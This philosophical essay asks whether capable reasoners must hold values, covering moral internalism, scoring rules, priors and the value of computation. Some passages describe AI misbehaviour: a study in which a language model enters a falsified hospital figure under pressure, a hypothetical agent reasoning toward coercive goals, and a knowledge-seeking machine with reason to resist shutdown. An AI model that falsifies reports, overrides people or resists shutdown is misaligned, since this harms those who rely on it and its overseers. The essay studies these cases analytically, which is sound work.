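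In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) distinguishes between deriving moral principles, intending to act on them, and revising them when they conflict. Lu would credit an AI with an ethics of its own only if it could do all three.

The philosopher Peter Railton suspects that moral ability and general intelligence develop together. He points to evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths, and suggests that engineers might not be able to remove a highly intelligent system's sensitivity to moral considerations without damaging its other abilities. Dung replies in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that being skilled at moral reasoning is not the same as having a moral goal. An AI might write excellent ethics papers even if its only goal is to make paperclips. If Railton is right, an amoral superintelligence could be less likely, but he doesn't claim that one is impossible, and the evidence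 from psychopaths is about human brains.

An AI that understands a moral claim still needs a way to find out whether it is true before it can believe it. The argument then needs a premise that philosophers call motivational internalism to show that this belief would motivate the AI. Bromwich (2013) defines internalism as the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. According to Finlay (2012), in *Metaethics*, externalists instead think a moral judgement motivates only people who have some relevant desire, such as a wish to do the right thing.

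The main argument for internalism is that moral judgements reliably motivate people. If a man says that eating meat is wrong and then orders a steak without hesitation, his friends will doubt that he meant it. Internalists can explain this doubt easily, whereas externalists have to suppose that nearly everyone happens to have a separate desire to act morally. Externalists can reply that people do have this desire, because parents spend years instilling it.

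The main objection to internalism, the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate, is the amoralist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes the amoralist as an apparently rational, strong-willed person who makes moral judgements and is indifferent to them. Externalists, who reject internalism, also cite psychopaths and people with depression. A severely depressed person may still believe that she ought to help her neighbour but be unable to care. Many internalists therefore claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and an AI might be neither.

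Brain research hasn't settled the matter. May (2012), in *Moral psychology, empirical work in*, explains that many opponents of Hume already accept that desires must come before normal action. They dispute whether a desire must also come before the moral belief. If a belief could produce a new desire, a machine that began with no moral desires might acquire some by reasoning.

Dung reports that in a 2020 survey, 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If these answers were independent, about 27% would accept or lean towards both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are especially likely to be externalists, which would make the share smaller.

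He also argues that internalism would not help the realist even if it were true, because it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. An internalist who meets an ethics professor with no interest in behaving well will conclude that her moral judgements aren't sincere, or that she lacks the relevant concepts. The internalist would conclude the same about an AI that said "killing is wrong" and then turned everyone into paperclips, but this would not prevent the AI from doing so. The realist needs a different premise, that enough reasoning would cause a mind to care about behaving well, and neither the survey nor the debate about amoralists directly supports it.

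### Language models that act against their own judgement

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested whether small language models do what they judge to be right. In one scenario, a hospital with an average emergency-room wait of 38 minutes will receive a bonus that covers three jobs if the figure is below 30. When asked which option an employee called Dana should choose, the model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently favoured entering the true figure. When told that it was Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

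Reblitz-Richardson then looked at scenarios in which this model's judgement was stable and it gave in to the pressure at least some of the time. In 19% of these, the model usually chose the option it had judged wrong, compared with 10% when he removed the pressure. The difference is borderline for a sample of this size, but a finer measure based on the model's probabilities shows it more clearly.

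Meta and the research institute Ai2 further trained the same base model, Meta's Llama 3.1, in different ways. Meta's version acted against its judgement under pressure, while Ai2's version, Tulu 3, showed no detectable gap between judgement and action. So whether a model acts on its moral judgements depends on how developers train it, as externalists would expect. An internalist could answer that a language model's verdicts are not moral judgements in the full sense.

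Reasoning about the stakes first made both OLMo-3 and Meta's model more likely to act on their own judgement. But in scenarios where obeying a written rule would harm a third party, reasoning made OLMo-3 more likely to obey it. The first result seems to support Müller and Cannon, while the second suggests that reasoning can also make a model follow a bad standard it has been given more closely.

### Vague and conflicting goals

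The paperclip maximiser has a single, precisely defined goal, which leaves it little to reflect on, whereas people have many goals, most of them vague. Another commenter on Müller and Cannon's paper suggested that ethical reasoning consists of weighing some desires against others and cannot create new ones from nothing. On this account, someone who claims that it is ethical to paint bananas purple must eventually appeal to something the listener already finds desirable. The banker who becomes a nurse may always have wanted to be useful. Reflection can still change a person's life completely by changing which of their desires they act on.

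Language models may be more like the banker than the paperclip maximiser. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025) describes "SuperClaude", a hypothetical helpful agent that handles long tasks by breaking them into smaller ones. When it finishes sorting some product reviews, it asks why it was sorting them and remembers that it was evaluating the product. It then asks why it was evaluating the product and remembers that a user told it to. The same habit could lead it to ask why it follows users' instructions. Its tendencies are spread across its weights, so it couldn't find the answer in a line of code.

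An agent with a clear final goal has little reason to question it, as Häggström argued. But an agent with a vague goal has good reason to work out what it means, because an agent is likely to fail to achieve a goal it misunderstands. SuperClaude might conclude that its goal is to be helpful in the way its makers intended. It might decide that it has only ever followed suggestions in the text it reads, and that it can write those suggestions itself. Or it might decide that preventing harm matters most and that people must be forced to be safe. Training on long tasks would discourage it from abandoning a task halfway, but would also reward it for thinking carefully about what a task is for.

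Goals that were easy to change could also become fixed when they conflict. An agent that wants both stamps and paperclips has to decide which to prioritize, and then has a reason to stop its future self from changing that priority.

One experiment gives some idea of what happens when language models can rewrite their own standing instructions. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models released between 2024 and late 2025 an empty set of instructions, tools to revise and test it, and the freedom to stop. Stroganov assigned no goal in some runs and in others asked the model to make itself happier or better, in whatever sense it chose. Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in what all six wrote. The two Claude models chose to stop in all their runs, but GPT-4o did in only one of nine. Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 rounds, and the final instructions still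 contained the same core values in different words.

These results count somewhat against the fear that reflection quickly leads to strange goals. However, the models had already been trained as helpful assistants, and Stroganov measured what they wrote rather than what they did. The hospital scenario shows that the two can differ greatly. He also didn't press the models to ask why they should follow instructions at all, the question that might lead SuperClaude astray.

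Reflection therefore gives little support to claim 5, because a mind that starts with bad or garbled goals may only make them more consistent. Claim 3, that evaluation must serve a task aim, still holds, since a mind can't judge one goal better than another without some standard. That standard could be a lasting want, like the wish for paperclips, but it could also be the aim of correctly answering which goal is better, so claim 4, that a general reasoner must have outcome preferences, remains open. If SuperClaude reasoned its way to a fixed goal, it would have acquired an outcome preference by reasoning, whereas claim 4 implies that it already needed one to reason well.

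## Is aiming at the truth already a value?

A machine whose only aim was to answer a question correctly would still need standards for how closely to follow the evidence, how sure to be before believing something, and which theory to favour when several fit the facts. If those standards are values, then claim 3, that a reasoner's evaluation of its thoughts must serve a task aim, implies that every reasoner has values, including one that only makes predictions.

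### Why follow the evidence?

Epistemic instrumentalism is the view that people ought to follow the evidence because doing so serves their goals. Sailors ought to check the barometer, for example, because they may drown if they ignore it. This "ought" is practical, like the one in "you ought to oil that hinge". The philosopher W. V. Quine similarly described the study of good reasoning as a branch of engineering that looks for effective ways to reach the truth.

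Thomas Kelly objected in 2003 that evidence gives us reason to believe things even on matters where we have no goal. Suppose a woman avoids reviews of a film because she doesn't want to know how it ends, but a stranger tells her the ending. Believing the stranger serves none of her goals and spoils the film for her, yet she still has good reason to believe it and would be making a mistake if she didn't. Some instrumentalists answer that the relevant goals belong to groups, because a community does better if its members believe what the evidence supports, whatever each of them cares about.

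Neither position implies that a machine must want something to reason well. If Kelly is right, the standard applies to reasoners regardless of what they want, so a machine could meet it without wanting anything. If the instrumentalists are right, a goal explains why anyone ought to meet the standard, but that goal could belong to the machine's users, as with a calculator.

### Believing truth and avoiding error

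Even someone who wants the truth has to decide how much error to risk for it. In *The Will to Believe* (1896), William James argued that anyone seeking knowledge is under two different commands, to believe truth and to avoid error. A person who believes nothing avoids all error but learns nothing, while one who believes everything they hear accepts many falsehoods along with all the truths.

A simple points system shows how the commands pull apart. Give a person 1 point for believing something true, take away w points for believing something false, and give 0 for having no opinion. If a statement has probability p on the evidence, believing it earns on average

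p × 1 − (1 − p) × w

This is above zero only when p is greater than w / (1 + w). Someone with w at 1 should believe anything more likely than not, while someone with w at 9 should believe only what is more than 90% likely. If a statement is 80% likely, the bolder person believes it and the more cautious one suspends judgment, though neither has misread the evidence.

James thought the choice between boldness and caution came from what he called our "passional life". He was arguing against the philosopher W. K. Clifford, who held that we should suspend judgement rather than believe on too little evidence. James compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound. He thought Clifford's caution was also a passion, the fear of being duped.

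But James also conceded that scientific questions rarely force anyone to decide, so someone who is only judging a claim can wait for more evidence. He thought discovery was different, and that the worst person to carry out an investigation is the man with "no interest whatever in its results". That remark is about people, who may stop looking when they are bored, and about what to investigate rather than what to conclude.

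### Rudner's drug and Jeffrey's vaccine

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that moral values enter the conclusions too. No amount of evidence completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want to be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but we can be less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. In the points system, w should be high for the drug and low for the buckles.

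Rudner thought the same was true throughout science. Quoting a textbook, he noted that there is "nothing sacred" about the 5% level statisticians often use to test hypotheses. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had been that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that nobody can accept a hypothesis without judging how bad a mistake would be, but concluded that scientists therefore shouldn't accept hypotheses. Suppose tests make it 99% probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That might be good enough for a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys, but not for a doctor who wants to inoculate children. A single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" can't suit both of them. If the scientist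 just reports the 99%, each can weigh the risk for themselves.

Jeffrey's policy would suit a value-free reasoner well, since the machine could supply probabilities and leave all judgements about harm to its users. But Jeffrey admitted to "great difficulties" with it. One is that physics books list Maxwell's equations as laws, without attaching a probability to them. Another is that the policy needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence fixes probabilities, which Jeffrey didn't have.

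Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who finds the probability to be 99% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99%. Jeffrey answered that the scientist needn't accept that hypothesis either. Jeffrey's answer is stronger, at least for machines, because a weather program can put the chance of rain at 70% without also having an opinion about whether 70% is correct. But somebody still has to decide how long the program should run before it prints a number, and that decision may depend on what is at stake.

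Other philosophers have defended Rudner's conclusion on different grounds. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, looks at how scientists communicate their results and how private decisions differ from public ones. An adviser who may only call a flood "likely" or "very likely", and whose confidence falls near the boundary between them, has to consider which wording would do more damage if it misled people. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, holds that scientists cannot completely exclude values even when they justify their hypotheses. For example, a pathologist must record a borderline tissue sample as a tumour or no tumour before anyone can calculate the tumour rate.

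A machine could avoid the adviser's problem by printing 0.87 instead of choosing a word. The pathologist's problem would be harder to avoid, because the machine learns from records that people have made. If the pathologists who labelled its training examples recorded every doubtful case as a tumour, the machine's probabilities would include their caution. That caution reflects a value in the system's history, as claim 1 describes.

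### How should we score a forecaster?

Training a machine to give probabilities also requires a scoring rule, a formula that turns a probability and the actual outcome into a penalty. The obvious rule is the distance from the truth, so that 70% on something true gets a penalty of 0.3. Benjamin Levinstein's *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017) shows that this rule can favour an absurd forecast. In its example, an urn contains a red, a green and a blue ball, and someone draws one at random. A forecaster who sensibly gives each colour 1/3 is off by 2/3 on the colour drawn and by 1/3 on each of the others, a total of 4/3. A forecaster who gives every colour a probability of 0, implying that no ball will be drawn, is off by a total of only 1, whichever ball is drawn.

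Squaring the distance fixes this. If an event has probability p and a forecaster reports f, the average penalty is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the forecaster, and the term before it is smallest when f equals p. Statisticians call a scoring rule like this one strictly proper, because reporting the exact probability is the only way to get the lowest average penalty. The log score is also strictly proper. Its penalty is −ln f if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't. Training a language model to give a higher probability to the word that came next improves its log score.

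Two proper scoring rules can disagree about which forecaster is better. Suppose two statements are both true. Forecaster A gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.05, and forecaster B gives 0.30 to both. Lower penalties are better.

| | A: 0.99 and 0.05 | B: 0.30 and 0.30 | Better forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.90 | 0.98 | A |
| Log score | 3.01 | 2.41 | B |

A was nearly right about one statement and badly wrong about the other. Squared error is at most 1 for a single statement, so A's good answer makes up for the bad one. The log score has no upper limit, and almost all of A's 3.01 comes from the 0.05. The statements themselves don't determine whether one confident mistake is worse than two tentative answers.

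The scoring rules would agree if one of the forecasters always gave the exact probabilities, because every strictly proper rule would give that forecaster the best score on average. The choice of rule therefore matters only for imperfect predictors, which all real ones are. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2011) shows which kinds of error each rule penalizes less. If the true chance of rain is 80%, forecasts of 70% and 90% have the same average squared error. The log score is better on average for 70%, the less certain forecast, while the spherical score, also a proper rule, is better for 90%.

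In another example, two football forecasters both give the home team a 50% chance of winning, and it wins. One had put 40% on a draw and 10% on an away win, and the other had put 25% on each. The log score is the same for both because it depends only on the probability given to what happened. Squared error gives a better score to the forecaster with the even split. The Ranked Probability Score gives a better score to the one who put 40% on a draw, because it counts a draw as closer to a home win than an away win is. All three rules are proper. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) argues against the Ranked Probability Score, and *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) recommends always including the log score when comparing forecasters.

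The choice of scoring rule also affects what an imperfect model learns. In *Optimal probabilistic forecasts*, Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2020) fitted forecasting models to particular scores and tested them on the same scores. Fitting to a score improved results on that score only when the model was close enough to the real process for the score to reward what it was meant to reward. Yet *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (2025) reports that very little research addresses how to choose between proper rules, and that most people use one of a few familiar ones.

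Levinstein derives the choice from the decisions that a forecast will inform. A homeowner can buy fire insurance that pays out 1 unit and costs q, and she should buy it if her estimate x of the chance of fire is above q. If there is a fire and she hasn't bought it, she is 1 − q worse off than she could have been. If there is no fire and she has bought it, she has wasted q. She doesn't yet know what the price will be, so she adds up the possible losses over all prices. In the case where the fire happens, she loses only at prices above x. If every price counts equally, the total is

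∫ₓ¹ (1 − q) dq = (1 − x)² / 2

which is half the squared error. She might instead give each price a weight of 1 / (q(1 − q)), so that a decision at a price of 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as one at 0.5. The total is then

∫ₓ¹ (1/q) dq = −ln x

which is the log score. So the log score suits someone who will have to act on very small or very large probabilities, as people do when they insure houses. Someone who only wants to know whether to cancel a picnic needs to be on the right side of about one half, and Levinstein recommends the spherical score for that.

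On Levinstein's account, a scoring rule summarizes the practical concerns of the person who will use the forecasts. Training a machine against the log score doesn't give it those concerns, such as a homeowner's wish that their house not burn down.

### Priors and simple theories

Evidence alone doesn't determine a probability, because a predictor also needs a starting point. Suppose an odd-looking coin lands heads three times in a row. Someone who began by treating every possible bias as equally likely should put the chance of another head at (3 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 80%. This is the same as starting with one imaginary head and one imaginary tail. Someone nearly sure the coin was fair might start with 50 of each, and should then put the chance at 53/103, about 51%. Both follow the same rule for learning from evidence and differ only in their priors, the probabilities they had before any tosses.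 After 8,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, they would both arrive at about 80%, but on many questions nobody has that much evidence.

Some philosophers think a prior expresses an attitude to risk. Richard Pettigrew defends a version of this view in his book *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, which Boris Babic (2025) reviews under the same title. Under squared error, a forecaster who puts the chance of heads at 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.01 if the coin lands heads and 0.81 if it lands tails. A forecaster who says 0.5 gets 0.25 either way. A cautious person will prefer the certain 0.25, while a gambler may risk 0.81 for the chance of getting only 0.01. Pettigrew argues that for any prior, some attitude to risk makes it permissible.

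One worry is that this lets a conspiracy theorist start out nearly certain of the conspiracy and stay that way. Babic raises a different objection, that people can't choose what to believe, so a rule for choosing beliefs can't guide them. This objection has less force for machines, because developers have some choice over a machine's starting beliefs through its design and training data. But the risk in question is the risk of a bad score, so a system could make bold predictions about coins without having any preference about how they land.

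A preference for simple theories works like a prior. The sequence 1, 2, 4, 8 might continue with 16, by doubling. It might also continue with 15, if each number is the most pieces that a cake can be cut into with zero, one, two, three and then four straight cuts. Both rules fit the first four numbers. Most people would bet on 16 because doubling is simpler, but someone who knew that the numbers came from cutting a cake should bet on 15. This suggests that a preference for simplicity is often a rough belief about what the world tends to be like. A physicist might also favour an elegant theory because it is beautiful or easy to work with, which would be more like a value, but a person can bet on 16 without wanting the answer to be 16.

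LawZero's planned system, an AI meant to understand the world without having preferences about it, couldn't avoid such choices. Fornasiere and colleagues want it to average over competing theories that fit past observations equally well, without any drive to find out which is right. Giving 15 and 16 a probability of one half each would already be a prior. Infinitely many other formulas fit the four numbers, so the system couldn't give them all equal probability. Rudolf Carnap, whose theory of probability Jeffrey discussed, described choosing a method for turning evidence into probabilities as a practical decision.

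### The classifier that counts one class double

Fornasiere and colleagues use classifiers, programs that sort things into categories, to show where a preference begins. They argue that a classifier trained on plain likelihood, which amounts to using the log score, has no preference, because this objective follows naturally from making observations. In their view, it does have a preference if its developers give one category double weight.

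Imagine a program that looks at photographs of moles and estimates the chance of cancer. Of the moles that look a certain way, 20% are cancerous. With plain training, the best answer the program can learn is 20%. If each cancer counts double, the average penalty for an answer of f becomes

−2 × 0.2 × ln f − 0.8 × ln(1 − f)

which is lowest when f is 0.4/1.2, or one third. The program will learn to answer 33% when the truth is 20%. The doubled rule is no longer proper, so Fornasiere and colleagues are right that something besides accuracy has got in. It is the developers' view that missing a cancer is worse than a false alarm. Rudner's drug has the same problem, except that here the judgement about harm is hidden inside a probability, where Jeffrey's doctor would not think to look for it.

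It doesn't follow that the program prefers anything. Its developers could have got the same answers from plain training by putting a second copy of every cancerous mole into the training set, and 33% would then have been accurate for that collection of photographs. Fornasiere and colleagues allow for something similar with language models, which they call free of goals only relative to the text used in training. Plain training on photographs from a specialist cancer clinic could mislead a family doctor just as badly as doubling would. A doctor who knew about the doubling could undo it, since the true chance is f / (2 − f), where f is the program's figure, and this turns one third into one fifth. The formula works only if the program has learned its task perfectly, because an imperfect program might have got better at spotting cancers by getting worse at recognising harmless moles, which no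 formula would reverse.

Neither version of the program has an outcome preference, because neither learns to give answers that increase or reduce cancer. The doubled version has a different, less honest task aim.

### When accuracy becomes a preference about the world

Philosophers often treat accuracy as a kind of utility, in arguments that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* traces to ordinary decision theory. This can make any accurate reasoner sound like an agent with a final goal, but whether it is one depends on what it is disposed to change. Suppose a forecaster has put a 90% chance on a shop closing down. She can find out more about the shop or burn it down, and her squared-error score can improve equally either way. Levinstein rules out the second option by assuming that a person's estimates don't affect the events they are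 about. A forecaster who only ever adjusts her estimates has a task aim, while one who would burn down the shop to improve her score has an outcome preference.

Wanting to know as much as possible would be an outcome preference too. James wrote that science "consults her heart" when it declares the endless discovery of facts a supreme good. A machine with that goal could use more telescopes and electricity, and would have a reason to object to being switched off. A machine that only had to answer the question it was given accurately would have no such reason once it had answered.

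Developers could fix a scoring rule, a prior and a threshold for belief before such a machine started work, often for their own moral reasons. Heylighen broadly counts any systematic preference between options as a value, so in his sense the machine would then have values. These values would rank answers and theories, and the machine could apply them all without favouring any state of the world. But a fixed standard for judging answers doesn't determine which of a million possible lines of thought a machine should try first.

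## Must a thinker with limited time rank its own thoughts?

A mathematician working on a hard problem can usually think of more approaches than she has time to try. A long proof has far too many possible sequences of steps to check one by one. A reasoner that reliably finds such proofs in an afternoon must skip nearly all of these sequences, so something has to determine which ones it tries. This is the strongest argument for claim 2, that a reasoner must evaluate its thoughts while reasoning.

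A reasoner could pick ideas at random without evaluating them, but this is slow. Suppose one idea out of 1,000 will work and each takes a minute to test. Trying them in random order takes about 500 minutes on average. If the reasoner could rate the ideas well enough to put the right one in the top ten, it would need at most ten minutes. With unlimited time, it would not need ratings, as long as it could recognise a solution. The argument therefore depends on time being limited, as it is for every real person and computer.

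### The value of a computation

In 1968, Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed that a computer could choose its computations by how much each was likely to improve its eventual decision. Good had chess in mind. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later developed the idea and used it to control a program for the board game Othello, as Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) recount in *Selecting Computations*. Russell and Wefald's measure is the value of computation, which in its simplest form is

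value of computation = E[value of the best choice afterwards] − value of the best choice now − cost of computing

Here E means the average over everything the computation might reveal, weighted by probability.

Suppose a chess program is choosing between castling, which it gives a 0.6 chance of winning, and sacrificing a knight, which it gives 0.5. If it had to move now it would castle, so the value of the best choice now is 0.6. It could also analyze the sacrifice further. Suppose that analysis is equally likely to put the sacrifice's chance of winning at 0.8 or 0.2. The program will sacrifice the knight if the result is 0.8, and castle with its 0.6 chance if the result is 0.2. The best choice afterwards is therefore worth (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.7 on average, an improvement of 0.1. The last term is the loss from using time on the clock, in the same units. If using that time would lower the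 program's chance of winning by 0.03, the computation has a value of 0.07 and is worth doing.

If looking further could only show that the sacrifice had a 0.55 or a 0.45 chance, the program would castle in either case, so the search would waste time. According to *Learning to select computations* (2017), a reasoner should stop and act on the best choice it has when no computation has a positive value.

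Rating a thought highly is therefore different from rating its subject highly. In the first case, the sacrifice looked like the worse move but was the better one to think about. Hay and colleagues criticise a popular family of Go programs for confusing the two ratings. Those programs chose which moves to simulate using rules designed for gamblers choosing among several slot machines. A gambler should be wary of machines that look bad, because she loses money when she tries a bad one. Simulating a bad move only takes time, yet the gambler's rules steer the program away from moves that currently look weak. Hay and colleagues' own rules, based on the value of computation, performed better in Go.

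The formula also works for a system that only makes predictions, where the choice is which probability to report. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) proves that under the log score, if the system reports right after a computation, the computation's value equals the amount of information it is expected to give about the answer, before any deduction for the time it takes. A forecaster who is at 50% expects a penalty of 0.693. If a calculation will move her to either 90% or 10%, her expected penalty afterwards is 0.325, so the calculation is worth 0.368 before that deduction. She can rank her calculations this way without caring whether the event happens. The predictor described earlier, which had no final goal to guide its thinking, could do the same.

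Information is a worse guide to which computations to run when the task is to choose an action. A chess program might learn a lot about which of two moves is better when the moves are so nearly equal that the choice hardly matters. Tuisov shows that choosing computations by information alone can capture an arbitrarily small fraction of the available value. Two reasoners with the same beliefs and the same available computations may therefore need to rank those computations differently if their tasks have different aims.

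### Three lemmas

A theorem prover is a program that searches for mathematical proofs. Suppose it could finish a proof by establishing any one of three lemmas, which are smaller results used to prove a larger one. It has estimated how likely each attempt is to succeed and how long it will take, and the attempts are independent.

| Lemma | Chance of success | Minutes | Chance per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
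| A | 0.5 | 10 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.2 | 2 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.1 | 5 | 0.02 |

The quickest order on average is B, A, C, which goes from the highest chance per minute to the lowest. The prover always spends 2 minutes on B. It needs A only if B fails, which has a probability of 0.8, and it needs C only if both fail, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The average time is

2 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 12 minutes

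The worst order is C, A, B, which takes

5 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.45 × 2 = 14.9 minutes

The prover has a 64% chance of finding a proof in any order, so a better ranking only saves time here.

Geiger and Barnett prove the rule in *Optimal Satisficing Tree Searches* (1991) by comparing the two possible orders of neighbouring attempts. If the prover tries A before B, it has a 0.5 chance of avoiding B's 2 minutes, which saves an average of 1 minute. If it tries B before A, it has a 0.2 chance of avoiding A's 10 minutes, which saves an average of 2 minutes. B should therefore go first, although A is much more likely to work. The same comparison puts A ahead of C.

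The ranking needs a task aim, because a 0.5 chance of success is meaningless until success is defined. It also needs a value for time relative to success. Any positive value gives the same order, but its size determines when to give up. If a proof is worth 30 minutes of computing, a 10% chance of one is worth only 3 minutes, so the prover should stop rather than spend 5 minutes on lemma C. If a proof is worth 60 minutes, the same chance is worth 6 minutes, so the prover should continue. A user could supply that figure and change it for the next problem.

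The calculation uses nothing else about the world, so the prover ranks its attempts in the same order whether an engineer will use the theorem to design a bridge or a bomb, and whether or not someone will delete the prover afterwards. A prover that ranks its attempts this way has the properties in claims 2 and 3 without needing the outcome preferences in claim 4.

Dividing the chance of success by the time needed doesn't always give the right order, as Tuisov also warns. Suppose the user needs an answer within 10 minutes. If the prover starts with B, it won't have time for A, and trying B and C gives it only a 28% chance of success. It should spend all 10 minutes on A, which gives it a 50% chance.

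An idea can also be worth trying because of where it leads. Geiger and Barnett compare search to digging for treasure at several sites, where a digger has to remove the top layer before reaching the next. A poor layer is worth digging through if there is a rich one underneath. Suppose a failed attempt at lemma C would reveal a fourth lemma that takes 1 minute and has a 0.8 chance of success. Together, C and the new lemma would take 5.9 minutes on average and have a 0.82 chance of success, or about 0.14 per minute. The prover should now try C first, although C is still the least promising lemma on its own. A prover that favoured ideas of this kind might seem curious, but it would be choosing them only to finish the proof sooner.

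### Choosing how to choose

Choosing which thought to have next also takes thought. If a reasoner always had to think about how to choose before choosing, it would never start on the problem. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) acknowledges that finding the best sequence of computations is intractable. But it adds that some effort spent on choosing can be better than none, since picking computations at random takes the least effort and performs the worst.

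Programs usually use a shortcut, such as assuming that the next computation will be the last. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever this shortcut favors more computation, the best possible policy would also continue computing. However, a program using the shortcut often stops too early, because it can take several computations to change a decision. It can also try the lemmas in the wrong order. If a proof is worth 30 minutes, A is worth 0.5 × 30 − 10 = 5 as a last attempt and B is worth 0.2 × 30 − 2 = 4, so the program starts with A. Starting with B is better, because the prover can still try A if B fails.

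At some point, then, a reasoner must apply a rule for choosing thoughts without first reasoning about it. The rule might be a line of code, a learned habit or a feeling that an idea is promising. It might not be a separate step. For example, most bad moves may never come to mind for a strong chess player. The argument from limited time shows that a good reasoner must favour some thoughts over others, and do so better than chance, but not that it must list its options and score them. Anyone who reads claim 2 as requiring a separate critic therefore needs another argument.

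Language models can be capable reasoners and still, as *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) reports, fail to ration their computing across questions. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that in a typical run of a reasoning model, 94.7% of the cost came from reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model generates before its answer. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave models several problems and a strict limit on total tokens. They first trained the models to predict how much reasoning a problem would take and whether it was worth attempting, then used reward training to improve how the models used their limited tokens. The largest gain was in mathematics, where scores were up to 417% higher than with the best alternative method on the same model.

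Some developers have used the value of computation itself as a training objective. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes a method by De Sabbata and colleagues that gives a chain of thought the reward

ln(P with reasoning / P without reasoning) − γ × number of tokens

P is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, and γ is the penalty for each token of reasoning. Suppose γ is 0.001 and the reasoning is 200 tokens long. If the reasoning raises P from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward is ln(0.6/0.2) − 0.20 = 0.90. If it raises P from 0.90 to 0.95, the reward is ln(0.95/0.90) − 0.20 = −0.15, and the model would have scored higher by answering immediately. Models trained this way learned to write less on easy problems and more on hard ones. The developers set the penalty, and the models could learn to think briefly without any lasting desire to save computing power.

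A program can also do the rating from outside the model. *CoT2-Meta* (2026) tested a system that controls which reasoning steps a language model develops further. The system was more accurate and used fewer tokens than two other methods that search through a tree of possible steps.

### Do better thinkers have to be agents?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that a very capable AI could work like Google Maps, which shows the best-scoring route and lets the user decide whether to take it. He called such a system a tool, as opposed to an agent, which would make the same calculation and then carry out the highest-scoring action itself. He thought it was a category error to describe the tool as wanting anything, since it has no reason to trick the user into taking its route.

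The writer Gwern Branwen disagrees in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argues, partly on commercial grounds, that people who ask for directions want to arrive, so they will prefer a system that drives them there. He also argues that agents will be better at reasoning and learning because they can choose what to compute and what to learn from. Some examples are worth more study than others, and some parts of a photograph matter more for recognizing what it shows. Many neural networks already have attention mechanisms that concentrate on the relevant parts of an input, and these have greatly improved translation and image recognition. Similarly, researchers who check a medical trial's results as they come in can often finish with a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial would need.

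A reasoner that doesn't have time to rank every thought might get much of the benefit by comparing just two. Queues show a similar effect. If people join queues at random, some queues become very long. If each person looks at two random queues and joins the shorter one, the longest waits get much shorter, and looking at a third queue helps much less.

Gwern's examples are good evidence for claim 2 but weaker evidence that a reasoner has to be an agent in Karnofsky's sense. He counts both attending to part of a photograph and running an experiment as actions. Tuisov's theory separates the two, because it covers computations that matter only through the resources they use and the final answer, and excludes steps that change the outside world. Google Maps could become much better at choosing which roads to examine and still only display a route.

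Gwern denies that a sharp boundary separates an algorithm from its surroundings. He argues that a system can do more if it also controls more of those surroundings, including which data people collect for it. He is right that thinking alone can't answer every question. A system used to find out whether a drug works would eventually need a trial. Aiming for accuracy would then not be enough, because the most informative trial might harm the patients. Either the system must take that harm into account or a person must approve its experiments. This is a reason to want values in a machine that acts, but the machine could reason well about the results without them.

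He also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. Even then, the proof only compares the best of each kind, and a tool could be worse than the best agent and still be an excellent general reasoner.

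### How the brain chooses thoughts

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks people choose their thoughts by how appealing those thoughts are. *Valence & Normativity* proposes that one part of the brain generates a thought and another, acting as a critic, gives it a single number called its valence. If the valence is positive, the thought stays and can lead to action, but if it is negative, the brain discards the thought and generates another. For example, someone lying in bed might think "I'm going to get up". If that thought has positive valence, they will probably get up. Otherwise, they will probably start thinking about staying in bed.

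Byrnes argues that prediction can't decide whether a person gets up or stays in bed, because the person can imagine both equally well. He traces valence to innate drives, such as the drive to eat when hungry, though experience extends it to everything else a person thinks about. Valence can also depend on how someone describes a plan to themselves. Going to the gym may have positive valence when they think of it as keeping a New Year's resolution, but presumably not when they think of the gym as loud, cold and smelly.

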